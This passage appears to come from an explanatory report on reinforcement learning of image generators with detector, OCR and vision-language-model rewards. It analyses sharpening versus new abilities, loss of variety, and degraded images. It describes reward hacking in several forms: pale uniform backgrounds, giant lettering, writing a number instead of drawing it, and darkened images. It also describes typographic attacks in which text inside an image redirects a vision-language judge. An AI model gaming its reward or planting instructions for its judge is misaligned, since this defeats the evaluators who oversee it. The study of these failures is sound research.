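The next table uses the strict rule. Its last column gives the number of images the original model must generate to have at least the same chance of success as the trained model has with one.

| Skill | Original, pass@1 | Original, pass@32 | Trained, pass@1 | Trained, pass@32 | Original images needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 4 |
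| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 10 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 5 |
| Position | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1.00 | more than 32 |
| Attribute binding | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 8 |

The benchmark as a whole needs 31 images, but Zhang and Liu point out that this number fits none of the six skills. Five of them need between 4 and 10 images, and position needs far more than 31.

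### Four skills that became more reliable

On single objects, two objects, counting and colours, the original model solved 347 of the 353 prompts at least once in 32 attempts. The trained model solves hardly any additional prompts, but it usually succeeds on the first attempt. Zhang and Liu call this sharpening, a label they apply when 32 or fewer attempts by the original model match one attempt by the trained model, and the share of prompts solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) rises by no more than 0.02.

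Sharpening extended to new prompts and even to a skill the model had not practiced. The training set contained only 160 different counting prompts, repeated many times, yet the model's score on unseen counting prompts rose from 0.55 to 0.94. The training set had no single-object prompts, but the score on those still rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

Reinforcement learning may do more than sharpen these four skills. The original model had left only six prompts unsolved, so there was almost no room for any other effect to show up, yet three of the six became solvable. One of them, "a carrot and a couch", went from 0 correct images out of 32 to 31.

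### Arrangements the model almost never drew

For "a dog right of a tie", most of the original model's images show a dog wearing a tie. The detector found both objects in 30 of the 32 images, but the dog was not to the right of the tie in any of them. When Zhang and Liu generated 128 images for the same prompt, one was correct. The trained model produced 29 correct images out of 32.

This was one of 31 position prompts that the original model never solved in 32 attempts. The trained model solved all of them, with an average success rate of 93%. To find out where the original model went wrong, Zhang and Liu looked at the images in which it had drawn both objects, using the larger sample of 128 images per prompt. It had arranged the objects correctly in 5% of those images on the 31 hard prompts and 48% on the other 69 position prompts. When the trained model drew both objects on the hard prompts,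 it arranged them correctly 98% of the time. The original model could draw the objects, but it was strongly biased toward a different layout.

The original model's chance of at least one success on a position prompt rose only slowly with more attempts. The table shows these chances, estimated from 128 images.

| Images | 1 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a success | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

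The trained model succeeds in a single attempt with probability 0.94, which is higher than the original model's chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. Zhang and Liu call this unlocking, though the original model could already produce most of the scenes. It succeeded at least once in 128 images for 20 of the 31 prompts. For the other 11, the data show only that its success rate was probably below 2.3%.

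After training, prompts that the original model had sometimes solved ended up ahead of prompts it had never solved on the other five skills, but not on position. This is better evidence that training did something new on position, because if it had only made existing successes more common, the sometimes-solved prompts should have ended up ahead there too.

| Correct images out of 32 before training | Position, success rate after | Other five skills, success rate after |
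|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 1–2 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 3–8 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 9–16 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Zhang and Liu give this comparison the most weight because it does not depend on how much room the original model left for improvement. It also fits their idea that a correction can carry over from one prompt to another. But the unsolved prompts did provide some signal of their own, since the original model's images earned at least two different rewards on 45 of the 47 GenEval prompts it never solved. For position prompts, these differences concerned only the objects and not their arrangement.

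Position may have behaved differently from the other skills because its prompts shared a common failure, because they were the largest group in training, or because they had the most room to improve. The experiment does not separate these factors, so the released model can't show which of them mattered.

Attribute binding falls in between. One image from the trained model does as well as eight from the original, as with sharpening, but the trained model also solved nine of the ten prompts the original never had, with an average success rate of only 24% across the ten. How this category is classified also depends on the scoring rule. The original had failed six of the ten prompts only because of an extra object, and under the official rule attribute binding counts as sharpened.

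Text rendering shows the same mixture. The original model has to generate 12 images to match one from the version trained on text. The trained version also rendered 37 of the 42 strings that the original never got right in 32 attempts, though neither model rendered "Mitochondria Powerhouse" correctly. Pass@32 rose by 0.11 for short strings and by 0.26 for those of 17 characters or more, where the original model had the most room to improve.

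### How much selection alone would achieve

Instead of sharpening the model through training, a user could generate several images, run the detector on each and keep the best, which takes less compute. Zhang and Liu calculated how much of the gain this would recover, capping each prompt's score at what the trained model achieved on it.

| Images to choose from | Position | Other five skills | All prompts |
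|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 46% | 34% |
| 4 | 26% | 76% | 59% |
| 8 | 41% | 90% | 73% |
| 32 | 63% | 97% | 85% |

Choosing the best of eight images from the original model recovers nine tenths of the gain on everything except position. The gain outside position is about two thirds of the total, and it consists mostly of images that the original model could already produce. Training still has value, because the trained model needs only one image and no detector, while selection needs eight images and eight detector runs every time.

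By another breakdown, new abilities account for less of the gain, since only 15% of it comes from prompts that the original model never solved in 32 attempts. Zhang and Liu treat this figure as a minimum because a position prompt that the original model solved once by luck counts as already solved.

### Which improvements come first

The released model shows only the end of training, so Zhang and Liu did two smaller runs to see the order in which abilities appear. They used a single GPU and groups of 8 images instead of 24. They trained on 60 of the 80 kinds of object and kept the other 20 for testing.

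One run trained the model on all the skills, for a total of 14,000 images. Its score on official prompts outside the training set rose from 0.51 to 0.56. Almost all of the gain at this stage was sharpening, meaning that the model succeeded more often on prompts it could already sometimes solve. On every skill, two images from the original model were enough to match one from the trained model, and the trained model succeeded only 2% of the time on prompts the original had never solved.

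The other run trained only on position prompts and lasted longer. The table compares prompts whose two objects both appeared in training with prompts whose objects were both new. "Hard prompts" are those the original model never solved in 32 attempts.

| Training images | Practised objects, all prompts | Practised objects, hard prompts | New objects, all prompts | New objects, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
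| 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 26,000 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 44,000 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 64,000 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 78,000 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 95,000 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.13 |

For the first 26,000 images, the two groups improved together and scores on the hard prompts barely rose. After that, the model began to solve hard prompts, much sooner for objects it had practised placing than for new ones. One new object in the prompt was enough to cause the delay. The model therefore seems to have built up the skill from corrections tied to particular objects. It did not learn the meaning of "right of" all at once and apply it to everything.

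Training on the exact prompt made no measurable difference. Of the 59 prompts whose objects appeared in training, 50 had themselves been used in training and 9 had not. Both groups scored 0.53 after 78,000 images, which is evidence against the model having simply memorised solutions.

An early rise in the reward is therefore poor evidence that a model is learning a new skill. However, each condition had only one training run and between 39 and 59 test prompts, and the position run stalled between 78,000 and 95,000 images for unknown reasons. Zhang and Liu leave open whether scores on new objects would catch up with more training. The result from Liu and colleagues suggests they largely would, since their model scored 0.84 on position with objects left out of its reinforcement learning prompts. That score uses the more lenient official rule and covers easy prompts as well as hard ones, so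 the comparison is rough.

### The same detector as teacher and examiner

All the pass@k results come from one generator and one training method. Zhang and Liu directed an AI agent, Claude Code, which wrote the experiment code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper. They say that they and a separate session of the agent checked the draft against the raw results. Independent replication would be especially useful.

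More seriously, the detector that judged these images also supplied the training reward, and no human rater checked its verdicts. Three of the six unsolved prompts outside position and attribute binding show how this can mislead. For "a purple bear", the model draws a purple toy, which the detector classifies as a teddy bear, a separate category. When Zhang and Liu rescored the images as teddy bears, every one passed, so the recorded success rate of zero depends on not counting a toy bear as a bear. A version trained without the KL penalty learned to draw the animal instead and passed every time. Its score rose, but whether it follows the prompt any better is a matter of opinion.

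Some position prompts raise a similar issue. For "a book above a laptop", the original model draws a book lying on a laptop, often hiding the laptop. Many people would accept that, but GenEval requires two visible objects with one higher in the picture. The trained model separates them and passes 31 times out of 32. Some of its improvement on this prompt may come from learning GenEval's definition of "above".

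In the human checks described earlier, the detector disagreed with annotators on about one image in six, which gives a rough idea of how much its errors could matter. If the detector tends to mark correct images as wrong when objects overlap or look unusual, a generator can raise its score by avoiding such images, without getting any more prompts right.

Errors of that size can't plausibly explain the whole rise in the position score, from 0.16 to 0.94, unless training made them far more common. The original model tended to put the tie on the dog, which is clearly a failure. The rise in the colour score, from 0.71 to 0.89, is small enough that the detector's errors could explain a substantial part of it. People could test this directly by grading images from before and after training without knowing which model made them.

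## What happens to the images when a detector gives the reward?

The trained generator in the last section had a KL penalty that kept it close to the original model. Liu and colleagues also released an unrestrained version, trained on the same GenEval reward without the penalty. Zhang and Liu ran both versions on the 553 GenEval prompts. Based on the detector's output, 92% of the unrestrained version's images passed the strict rule, compared with 91% of the restrained version's, and the two versions' scores on each skill were within 0.04 of each other.

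The pictures are easy to tell apart, however. Zhang and Liu report that every image from the unrestrained version has the same pale background, and that different random seeds give nearly the same composition. Their evidence is four images for each of seven prompts, and they did not measure how uniform the backgrounds are across the other 546. Still, the same pale background appears behind a purple bear, a fork and a cow, which is unlikely to be due to how the examples were chosen. Automatic quality scores also fell sharply when Liu and colleagues measured them on a separate set of prompts.

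GenEval prompts name objects and sometimes their number, colour or position, but they don't specify a background. Plain backgrounds may still raise the score. The detector may find objects more easily without clutter, and a busy scene is more likely to contain an extra object, which lowers the score. Both explanations are conjectures, but researchers could test them by pasting the same objects onto plain and busy backgrounds and comparing the rewards.

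### Gains and losses on individual prompts

The two versions have similar averages but differ widely on some prompts. Zhang and Liu counted 117 prompts on which the two success rates differ by more than 0.1. The unrestrained version did better on 62 of them and worse on 55. Some of these differences are noise, because two independent batches of 32 images with a true success rate of 0.8 will differ by that much about a quarter of the time. Chance cannot plausibly explain the largest ones. The table shows how many images out of 32 the detector judged correct.

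| Prompt ("a photo of...") | Original | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| a purple bear | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| a brown orange | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| a red orange and a purple broccoli | 1 | 0 | 26 |
| a red umbrella and a blue couch | 24 | 31 | 9 |
| a white sandwich | 9 | 27 | 1 |
| a cow and a horse | 9 | 30 | 3 |
| a yellow fork | 29 | 32 | 21 |
| a tie right of a baseball bat | 0 | 30 | 3 |

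Ten prompts ended more than 0.1 below the original model's success rate when it was trained without the penalty, compared with only one when it was trained with the penalty. For "a white sandwich", the success rate fell from 0.28 to 0.03 without the penalty but rose to 0.84 with it. Training with the penalty improved the success rate on nine of the ten prompts, so the model could learn those prompts from this reward.

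The detector registers these failures, unlike the pale backgrounds. Training can still cause them because it raises the average reward over the training prompts, and only 6% of those were simple colour prompts like the one for the sandwich. A loss on a few colour prompts could therefore have little effect on the average.

Eight of the ten prompts specify colours. The unrestrained version scored 0.93 on colours overall, higher than the restrained version's 0.89, so if the pale style washes colours out, it does so only for some objects.

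The loss of variety may explain more. When the original model's images differ from seed to seed, some can be right even if most are wrong. If 9 of 32 images are correct, a user who generates eight white sandwiches has about a 95% chance of getting at least one that passes, compared with 25% if only 1 of 32 is correct. If every seed leads to nearly the same picture, a prompt tends to succeed or fail as a whole. Zhang and Liu saw this with "a cow and a horse", where the seeds had collapsed onto one composition that usually failed.

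### The purple bear

For the prompt "a purple bear", none of the original model's 128 images passed, but all 32 from the unrestrained version did. The original model draws a purple toy, which the detector classifies as a teddy bear rather than a bear, so the reward is 0 however purple the toy is. The model would learn nothing from a group made up only of such images.

"A purple bear" was not a training prompt, so the change must have come from training on other prompts. Zhang and Liu argue that the original model draws a toy because of how it interprets the words. The KL penalty discourages changes to this interpretation wherever "bear" occurs. Without the penalty, if live bears scored higher than toys in other prompts, training could have changed how the model draws bears in general. Zhang and Liu did not track the change during training, but the results for "a red train and a purple bear"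 fit this account. The original model got that prompt right in none of 128 images, the restrained version in 1 of 32 and the unrestrained version in 13 of 32.

This is hard to call reward hacking, since the animal is the more literal answer to the prompt. The prompt "a brown orange" gives stronger evidence of real improvement. The original model colours the fruit orange, which is wrong, while the unrestrained version draws a dried slice, a sensible answer to an odd request. The restrained version failed every time on both prompts, so the penalty also seems to have blocked some useful changes.

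Even without the penalty, some words in the prompts still produced objects outside the detector's intended category. In GenEval, "kite" means the kind that flies on a string, but all three models draw a bird of prey for "a black kite and a green bear", and none of their images passes. The bird is a reasonable interpretation, since the black kite is a species of bird. "A white kite" passed only 3 times out of 32 without the penalty and never with it.

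The detector's categories may also have hurt results for "a black teddy bear", which fell from 31 correct images to 24 in the unrestrained version. If the model had learned to draw a live animal for "bear", it might sometimes have done the same for "teddy bear", but this is a guess.

### Repeated layouts in the restrained version

The pictures changed despite the KL penalty. Zhang and Liu compare the model trained with the penalty to the original on three position prompts, using the same eight random seeds. On two of the prompts, the original model tends to merge the objects into one scene, such as the dog wearing a tie. For "a cake below a baseball bat", the detector doesn't find both objects in any of the original model's 32 images. The trained model draws the two objects apart and correctly arranged on a plain background, with nearly the same composition for every seed.

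The separation follows from GenEval's position rule, which a tie around a dog's neck rarely satisfies, though that may be the more natural picture. The reward also gives no credit for variety, because the program scores each image separately. Twenty-four images with the same correct layout earn the same average reward as 24 with different correct layouts, so once one layout passes reliably, finding another does not raise the score.

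For this version, Zhang and Liu measured the loss of variety as well as showing it. They used DINOv2, a vision network that converts similar images into similar lists of numbers. For each of 200 prompts, they generated eight images and averaged the cosine distance between every pair of lists, which is 0 when the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. The average fell by a third, from 0.36 to 0.24.

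They point out that part of this fall is due to more of the images being correct. Wrong images can be wrong in many ways, so a model that makes fewer mistakes will show less variety even if its correct images are as varied as before. To check how much this matters, they repeated the measurement using only correct images, on the 127 prompts for which both models had at least three correct images out of eight.

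| Skill | All images, before | All images, after | Correct images, before | Correct images, after | Prompts in the correct-only comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 49 |
| Two objects | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 20 |
| Counting | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 8 |
| Colours | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 9 |
| Position | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 7 |
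| Attribute binding | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 34 |
| Overall | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 127 |

Among correct images, the average still fell from 0.34 to 0.24, so the disappearance of failures explains little of the overall loss of variety. It explains more of the loss on position prompts, where the original model's many failures added to its variety. The position figure for correct images comes from only seven prompts, because the original model rarely got three out of eight images right.

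The distance combines everything that DINOv2 responds to, so it cannot show how much of the change is in the layout, the background or the style. There is also no obvious point at which a lower distance becomes a problem. It means less choice for someone who generates eight pictures and picks one, but no loss for someone who wants a single correct picture.

Liu and colleagues reported that "very little reward hacking" occurred with the penalty, and that neither quality nor diversity suffered appreciably. The automatic scores behind this claim rate one image at a time, so they cannot detect repetition across images. They were also measured on DrawBench, a general collection of prompts, whereas Zhang and Liu measured variety on GenEval prompts, which closely resemble the training data. The two findings could both be right if the repeated layouts are mostly confined to prompts like those used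 in training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the version trained with the penalty still shows occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

### An earlier reward with looser prompts

Researchers used detectors to reward composition before Flow-GRPO existed. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) compiled a list of 532 common objects, trained Stable Diffusion 2 on 450 of them and kept the other 82 for testing. UniDet, a detector trained on several large datasets, gave the reward. It can recognise far more kinds of object than the 80 in GenEval.

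According to Zhang and colleagues' project page, each prompt joined two objects with a phrase such as "and", "next to", "near" or "beside". None of these phrases specifies which object goes on which side, so a picture of a backpack near an apple can have many more layouts than a picture of GenEval's "a dog right of a tie".

Zhang and colleagues evaluated composition with an object detection score and with side-by-side pictures from before and after training. They also trained one model on three rewards at once, for composition, human preference and a fairer range of skin tones. On each measure, it achieved more than 80% of the performance of a model trained for that goal alone. A detection score doesn't measure whether layouts have become repetitive, so it is still unknown whether looser prompts would preserve more variety than GenEval's do.

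### Oversized text

The most visible effect of an OCR reward is larger letters. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO to compare it with their own training method, GDRO. The Flow-GRPO model learned to write the requested words very large, which often made the rest of the scene worse. In one example, a map became a giant banner with none of the features of a map.

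Another example suggests why this happens. A generator trained with GDRO wrote the requested words correctly but at a slant. People could read them, but the OCR model could not read them all, and the image scored 0.50. The Flow-GRPO model drew larger, straighter letters for the same prompt and scored 1. The reward formula counts wrong letters and has no term for size or angle. But if the OCR model misreads small or slanted text more often, large upright letters will get higher rewards on average, and training will make them more common.

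Wang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, but they also ran a study with 21 people. Each person saw 20 sets of four images and picked a winner in each set for text accuracy, match to the prompt and general quality. Participants could call a tie between the three trained models. The table gives each model's share of the 420 votes on each question.

| Model | OCR score | Text accuracy | Match to prompt | Quality |
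|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 0.58 | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, earlier in training | 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, later in training | 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie between trained models | | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

People mostly saw no difference in text accuracy between the trained models, although the models' OCR scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. The last part of the rise in scores therefore seems to come more from letters that are easier for the OCR model to read than from better spelling. Over the same stretch of training, Flow-GRPO's share of the votes for quality fell by more than half.

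Its share of the votes for matching the prompt fell almost as much, even though the reward was supposed to improve prompt alignment. The prompts in this task describe a scene as well as the words to be shown. One asks for a highway billboard against rolling hills and a clear blue sky. If the lettering fills the picture, the hills disappear and the image follows less of the prompt.

These percentages are rough because they come from only 20 sets of images, and they may also be biased because the researchers were promoting a competing method. Their main text gives the group size, batch size and learning rate for the Flow-GRPO runs but not the KL weight, so it is unclear how much the training penalized these models for drifting from the original model.

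A second human study, with a different generator, had a similar result. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, used Flow-GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3 on an OCR reward, raising its text accuracy from 0.58 to 0.91. Twelve expert raters compared images for 100 prompts and judged the trained model worse than the original on both aesthetics and quality. Mao and colleagues say that OCR rewards lead to excessive emphasis on text. They too were proposing an alternative to Flow-GRPO, and their main comparison seems to have had no KL penalty, since they tested a version with the penalty separately. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a model trained to render text with the penalty kept nearly all of its measured quality, so rewarding legible text does not inevitably cause this damage.

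### Lost detail and short prompts

Wang and colleagues also trained FLUX.1-dev on the GenEval reward. In the pictures they show, most of the fine detail was gone by the time the model scored 0.85, and at 0.89 the images looked almost like flat drawings. The human study did not cover this task, so the measured evidence comes from UnifiedReward, which was not part of the training reward. Here it rated the images from 1 to 5.

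| Reward used in training | Stage (trained score) | Match to prompt | Coherence | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Original (0.62) | 3.30 | 3.62 | 3.24 |
| GenEval | Earlier (0.85) | 3.44 | 3.53 | 3.11 |
| GenEval | Later (0.89) | 3.45 | 3.51 | 3.09 |
| OCR | Original (0.58) | 3.26 | 3.76 | 3.26 |
| OCR | Earlier (0.87) | 3.29 | 3.73 | 3.18 |
| OCR | Later (0.95) | 3.12 | 3.71 | 3.05 |

The ratings for coherence and style fell with both rewards. The match to the prompt kept rising in the GenEval runs, but in the OCR runs it rose slightly and then fell below its starting point. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the prompts. "A photo of two trains" mentions no station, weather or light, so an image can lose all of these and still match it perfectly. The OCR prompts do describe such details, so leaving them out worsens the match.

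The changes are small on a five-point scale, and UnifiedReward is an imperfect judge, as the darkened pictures in the Pref-GRPO experiments showed. The style ratings match the visible loss of detail in the pictures, but no one has published a human study of these GenEval-trained FLUX models, so it is unknown how much the loss matters to people.

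## What happens to the images when a vision-language model gives the reward?

The OCR reward gave no credit for the hills behind a billboard, so the generator could drop them without lowering its reward. A vision-language model can score an image against the whole prompt, including the hills, which removes one reason for images to lose their scenery. But the score comes from a large neural network instead of a short rule, so developers can't work out in advance which features of an image will raise it.

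### From a caption to a score

Black and colleagues compared LLaVA's description of an image with the prompt by means of BERTScore, which represents every word of a text by a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. They took the recall version:

recall = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ sim(pᵢ, dⱼ)

Here p₁ to pₘ are the words of the prompt, the dⱼ are the words of the description, and sim is the cosine similarity between two lists of numbers. The formula finds the closest match in the description for each word of the prompt and averages these similarities.

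Suppose the prompt is "a dolphin riding a bike". The description "a dolphin on a bicycle" scores well, because the prompt's important words have close matches in it. "A dolphin in the sea" scores lower, because nothing in it resembles "bike". "A cartoon dolphin riding a bike under a sign" still scores well, because recall does not penalise extra words. The generator can add things to the picture without losing reward, as long as LLaVA's description still includes what the prompt asked for.

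The score also depends on which details LLaVA's description includes. If it describes an image as "a dog and a tie", the reward is the same whichever side the dog is on.

### From a question to a score

VQAScore avoids this problem by putting the whole prompt into one question and using the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Training will favour an image that scores 0.8 over one that scores 0.6, even though the first may not match the prompt better. The single score also does not show which part of the prompt an image got wrong.

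General vision-language models learn to talk about images, not to grade them, so many developers fine-tune the judge first. A common method uses pairs of images for which people have picked a winner, and minimises

loss = −log σ( r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c) )

where x_w is the winning image, x_l the losing one, c the prompt, r the judge's score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls as the winner's score pulls ahead of the loser's. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. A score of 3.1 from such a judge has no meaning except in comparison with the scores of other images.

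*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) combines the comparison with the yes-or-no question. Its judge receives a new image and a reference image made from the same prompt, along with criteria such as whether the objects and the text are correct. The reward is the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether the new image is better.

Other judges score several qualities separately. *RationalRewards* (2026) scores how faithfully an image follows the prompt, its physical quality and its text rendering. The top mark for text requires words that are correct, legible and "integrated well into the image". That should discourage the giant letters that the OCR reward encouraged, if the judge applies its criteria reliably to images from a generator trained on its scores.

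### Animals on bikes

In the first alignment experiment with a VLM reward, Black and colleagues used DDPO to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 on only 135 prompts, which paired each of 45 common animals with cycling, playing chess or washing dishes.

In the published examples, the images match their prompts much better as training proceeds. The improvement also carries over to animals that were not in the training prompts, to everyday objects and to a new activity, as in "a duck taking an exam". The rise in BERTScore is less striking, but Black and colleagues point out that a small change in this score can correspond to a large difference in relevance.

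Black and colleagues' two explanations for the drift towards a cartoon style call for different remedies. If drawings of such scenes outnumber photographs in the original training data, most of the generator's early successes would be cartoons, and reinforcing them would make cartoons more common even if LLaVA scored every image correctly. If the cause is instead that LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily, a better vision-language model would fix the drift.

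Researchers could test the LLaVA explanation without any training by having LLaVA describe photographs and cartoons of the same scenes, then comparing the rewards. Both explanations could also be right.

The published pictures probably understate how far the images can deteriorate. Black and colleagues checked each model's saved versions by hand and took their examples from the last version before the images began to get worse.

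### Writing the number instead of drawing it

In another DDPO run, on counting prompts, the image generator produced eight turtles under the lettering "sixx ttutttas". Black and colleagues compare the lettering to a typographic attack, in which someone adds words to an image to make a model misjudge its content.

The weakness probably comes from CLIP. LLaVA receives images through CLIP's image encoder, which learned by matching pictures with captions. The caption of a shop front or a book cover often repeats the words in the picture, so reading those words helps with the matching. *QuISE* (2026), which proposes a defence against typographic attacks, summarises earlier findings that CLIP can classify a picture by a misleading label instead of by what the picture shows, and that its image encoder mixes up written and visual concepts. If the encoder produces similar numbers for the written word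 "six" and a group of six animals, LLaVA may describe either one as six animals.

The scoring formula may have made the trick easier. Even an accurate description, such as "turtles under the word six", contains the word "six", which raises recall. BERTScore takes context into account, so this description might score slightly lower than "six turtles", but it would still score higher than one without a number. The published example does not show whether the reward came from a wrong description of the image or from the way the formula scored an accurate one.

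Drawing letters is also easier to learn than counting. The generator has to coordinate the whole picture to draw exactly six turtles, but it can add a few rough letters to almost any picture. The letters did not have to spell the word correctly.

In a separate DDPO experiment, Black and colleagues trained one model on four prompts, using ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences, as the reward, and checked the images with Aesthetic Score. Within 25,000 scored images, Aesthetic Score had dropped for "four wolves in the park", again a counting prompt. They read the drop as a sign of over-training on the reward, but describe it as neither severe nor unusually fast.

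Text in an image can still influence newer judges. *QuISE* reports that researchers have extended typographic attacks to vision-language models that write answers, and have shown that text in an image can also work as an instruction that redirects the model. In principle, a generator that spells well could learn to write a sentence in the image that makes the judge answer "yes". But it would first have to produce such a sentence by chance, and most of the damage in published training runs is of other kinds.

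### Four rewards on one generator

Hong and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a VLM reward and other kinds. They trained Janus-Pro-1B, an image generator with about a billion parameters, in four runs of up to about 3,000 steps, each with a different reward. One run used HPS, a preference score that favours attractive images, another used Grounding DINO, an object detector, and a third combined the two. The fourth used ORM (outcome reward model), a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

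They tracked eight scores throughout. Each single reward improved its own score and those closely related to it, while others fell.

| Reward used in training | Scores that rose | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, Aesthetic Score | Grounding DINO, ORM |
| Grounding DINO | Grounding DINO | HPS, Aesthetic Score, DeQA |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, Aesthetic Score, DeQA |

DeQA measures low-level image quality, so its fall in the ORM run suggests that a VLM reward can raise the alignment score while the pictures get worse. With HPS alone, the scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. The combined reward gave steadier but smaller gains, and the images still had exaggerated colours.

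VQAScore, PickScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any of the runs. The VQAScore result matters most because VQAScore, like ORM, is supposed to measure how well an image matches its prompt. A large general improvement in prompt alignment should have raised both scores, so part of the gain in the ORM run may be specific to ORM.

HPS led to vivid, oversaturated images. The detector, Grounding DINO, and ORM both led to the simpler, object-centred scenes described earlier, even though ORM could in principle judge the whole scene. Deformities such as duplicated limbs appeared with every reward, and in one image a human body had merged with the head of a bear.

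It is less clear that training caused these deformities. The main set of example images includes none from the original Janus-Pro for comparison. An artifact score that Hong and colleagues developed did not improve meaningfully during any of the four runs, which is consistent with the deformities being there before training and none of the rewards correcting them.

Other results suggest the opposite. Hong and colleagues also tested the trained models on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require general knowledge, such as "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival". GPT-4o rated the images for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. The table includes results from repeating the experiment with the larger Janus-Pro-7B.

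| Reward | 1B: consistency | 1B: realism | 1B: aesthetics | 7B: consistency | 7B: realism | 7B: aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

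The ORM-trained models beat the originals on all six ratings, including realism and aesthetics, even though the smaller model's DeQA and Aesthetic Score got worse during training. The smaller model started out weak enough that training with any of the rewards improved every rating. The larger model started out stronger, and training it with either HPS or Grounding DINO lowered its realism rating.

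These ratings weaken the case that the ORM run damaged the images overall, but they aren't conclusive, because GPT-4o is also a vision-language model and may overlook some of the same defects as ORM. In the paired test described earlier, ORM usually gave a malformed image the same score as a clean one.

Janus-Pro is also autoregressive, building its images piece by piece, so it can only be inferred that these results apply to diffusion and flow models. The inference is safest for the kinds of error ORM misses, because ORM scores only the finished image, whatever generator made it. It is weaker for the particular deformities, since a flow model changes the whole image at every step and may produce different ones.

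### A flow model that turned dark

There is little direct evidence from flow models. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers that build on Flow-GRPO, but most of the image results it tabulates come from GenEval and from preference scores such as PickScore and HPS. Few published studies seem to train a diffusion or flow model on VQAScore alone and report what happens to the images.

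The Pref-GRPO experiment is the closest substitute for a test with a pure alignment reward. Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on UnifiedReward, a fine-tuned vision-language model that judges quality as well as prompt alignment, and the images became unnaturally dark. The 5,000 training prompts were much more varied than GenEval's. The table adds two later variants of the training, explained below. UniGenBench is a benchmark of 600 detailed prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

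| Training | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward | ImageReward | Aesthetic Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 3.04 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward, raw scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 3.14 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward, win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 | 3.20 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.5 | 70.5 | 3.26 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

With raw scores, every measure improved, including alignment benchmarks not used in training. The model did get better at following prompts, but none of these measures showed the darkness of its images. In the Janus-Pro runs, by contrast, falling scores gave a warning.

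The gains on GenEval are small compared with those from training on GenEval's own rule. The position score rose only from 18.5% to 21.3%, and Wu and colleagues saw a similarly modest rise, from 22% to 30%, when they trained the same generator with their own judge. Flow-GRPO's detector reward raised the score from 24% to 99%, but the comparison is not fair because that run used a different generator and trained heavily on position prompts. So far, training FLUX.1-dev with a general judge and general prompts has done little to improve how it places objects relative to each other.

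Pref-GRPO avoided the dark pictures, but it changed both the judge and how judgments were turned into rewards. Wang and colleagues therefore did another run that kept UnifiedReward as the judge. They compared the scores of every pair of images in a group and rewarded each image by its win rate, the share of the other images it outscored. The images drifted towards darkness much less, though the evidence is again a set of example images.

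Wang and colleagues take this as support for their view that the trouble comes from magnifying tiny differences in score, but the arithmetic does not fit that explanation well. In a group of eight without ties, the win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, so the group advantages are always ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22. An image that wins by 0.001 gets the same advantage as one that wins by a full point, so tiny differences are still magnified. If the judge favours dark images, the darkest one still tends to win.

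Converting scores to win rates limits the influence of outliers. An image that scores far above the other seven can have an advantage of up to 2.65 with raw scores, but only 1.53 with win rates. If unusually dark images tended to get unusually high scores, this limit would slow the drift. The reason is uncertain, but with the same judge, the images were more visibly damaged under one training rule than under another.

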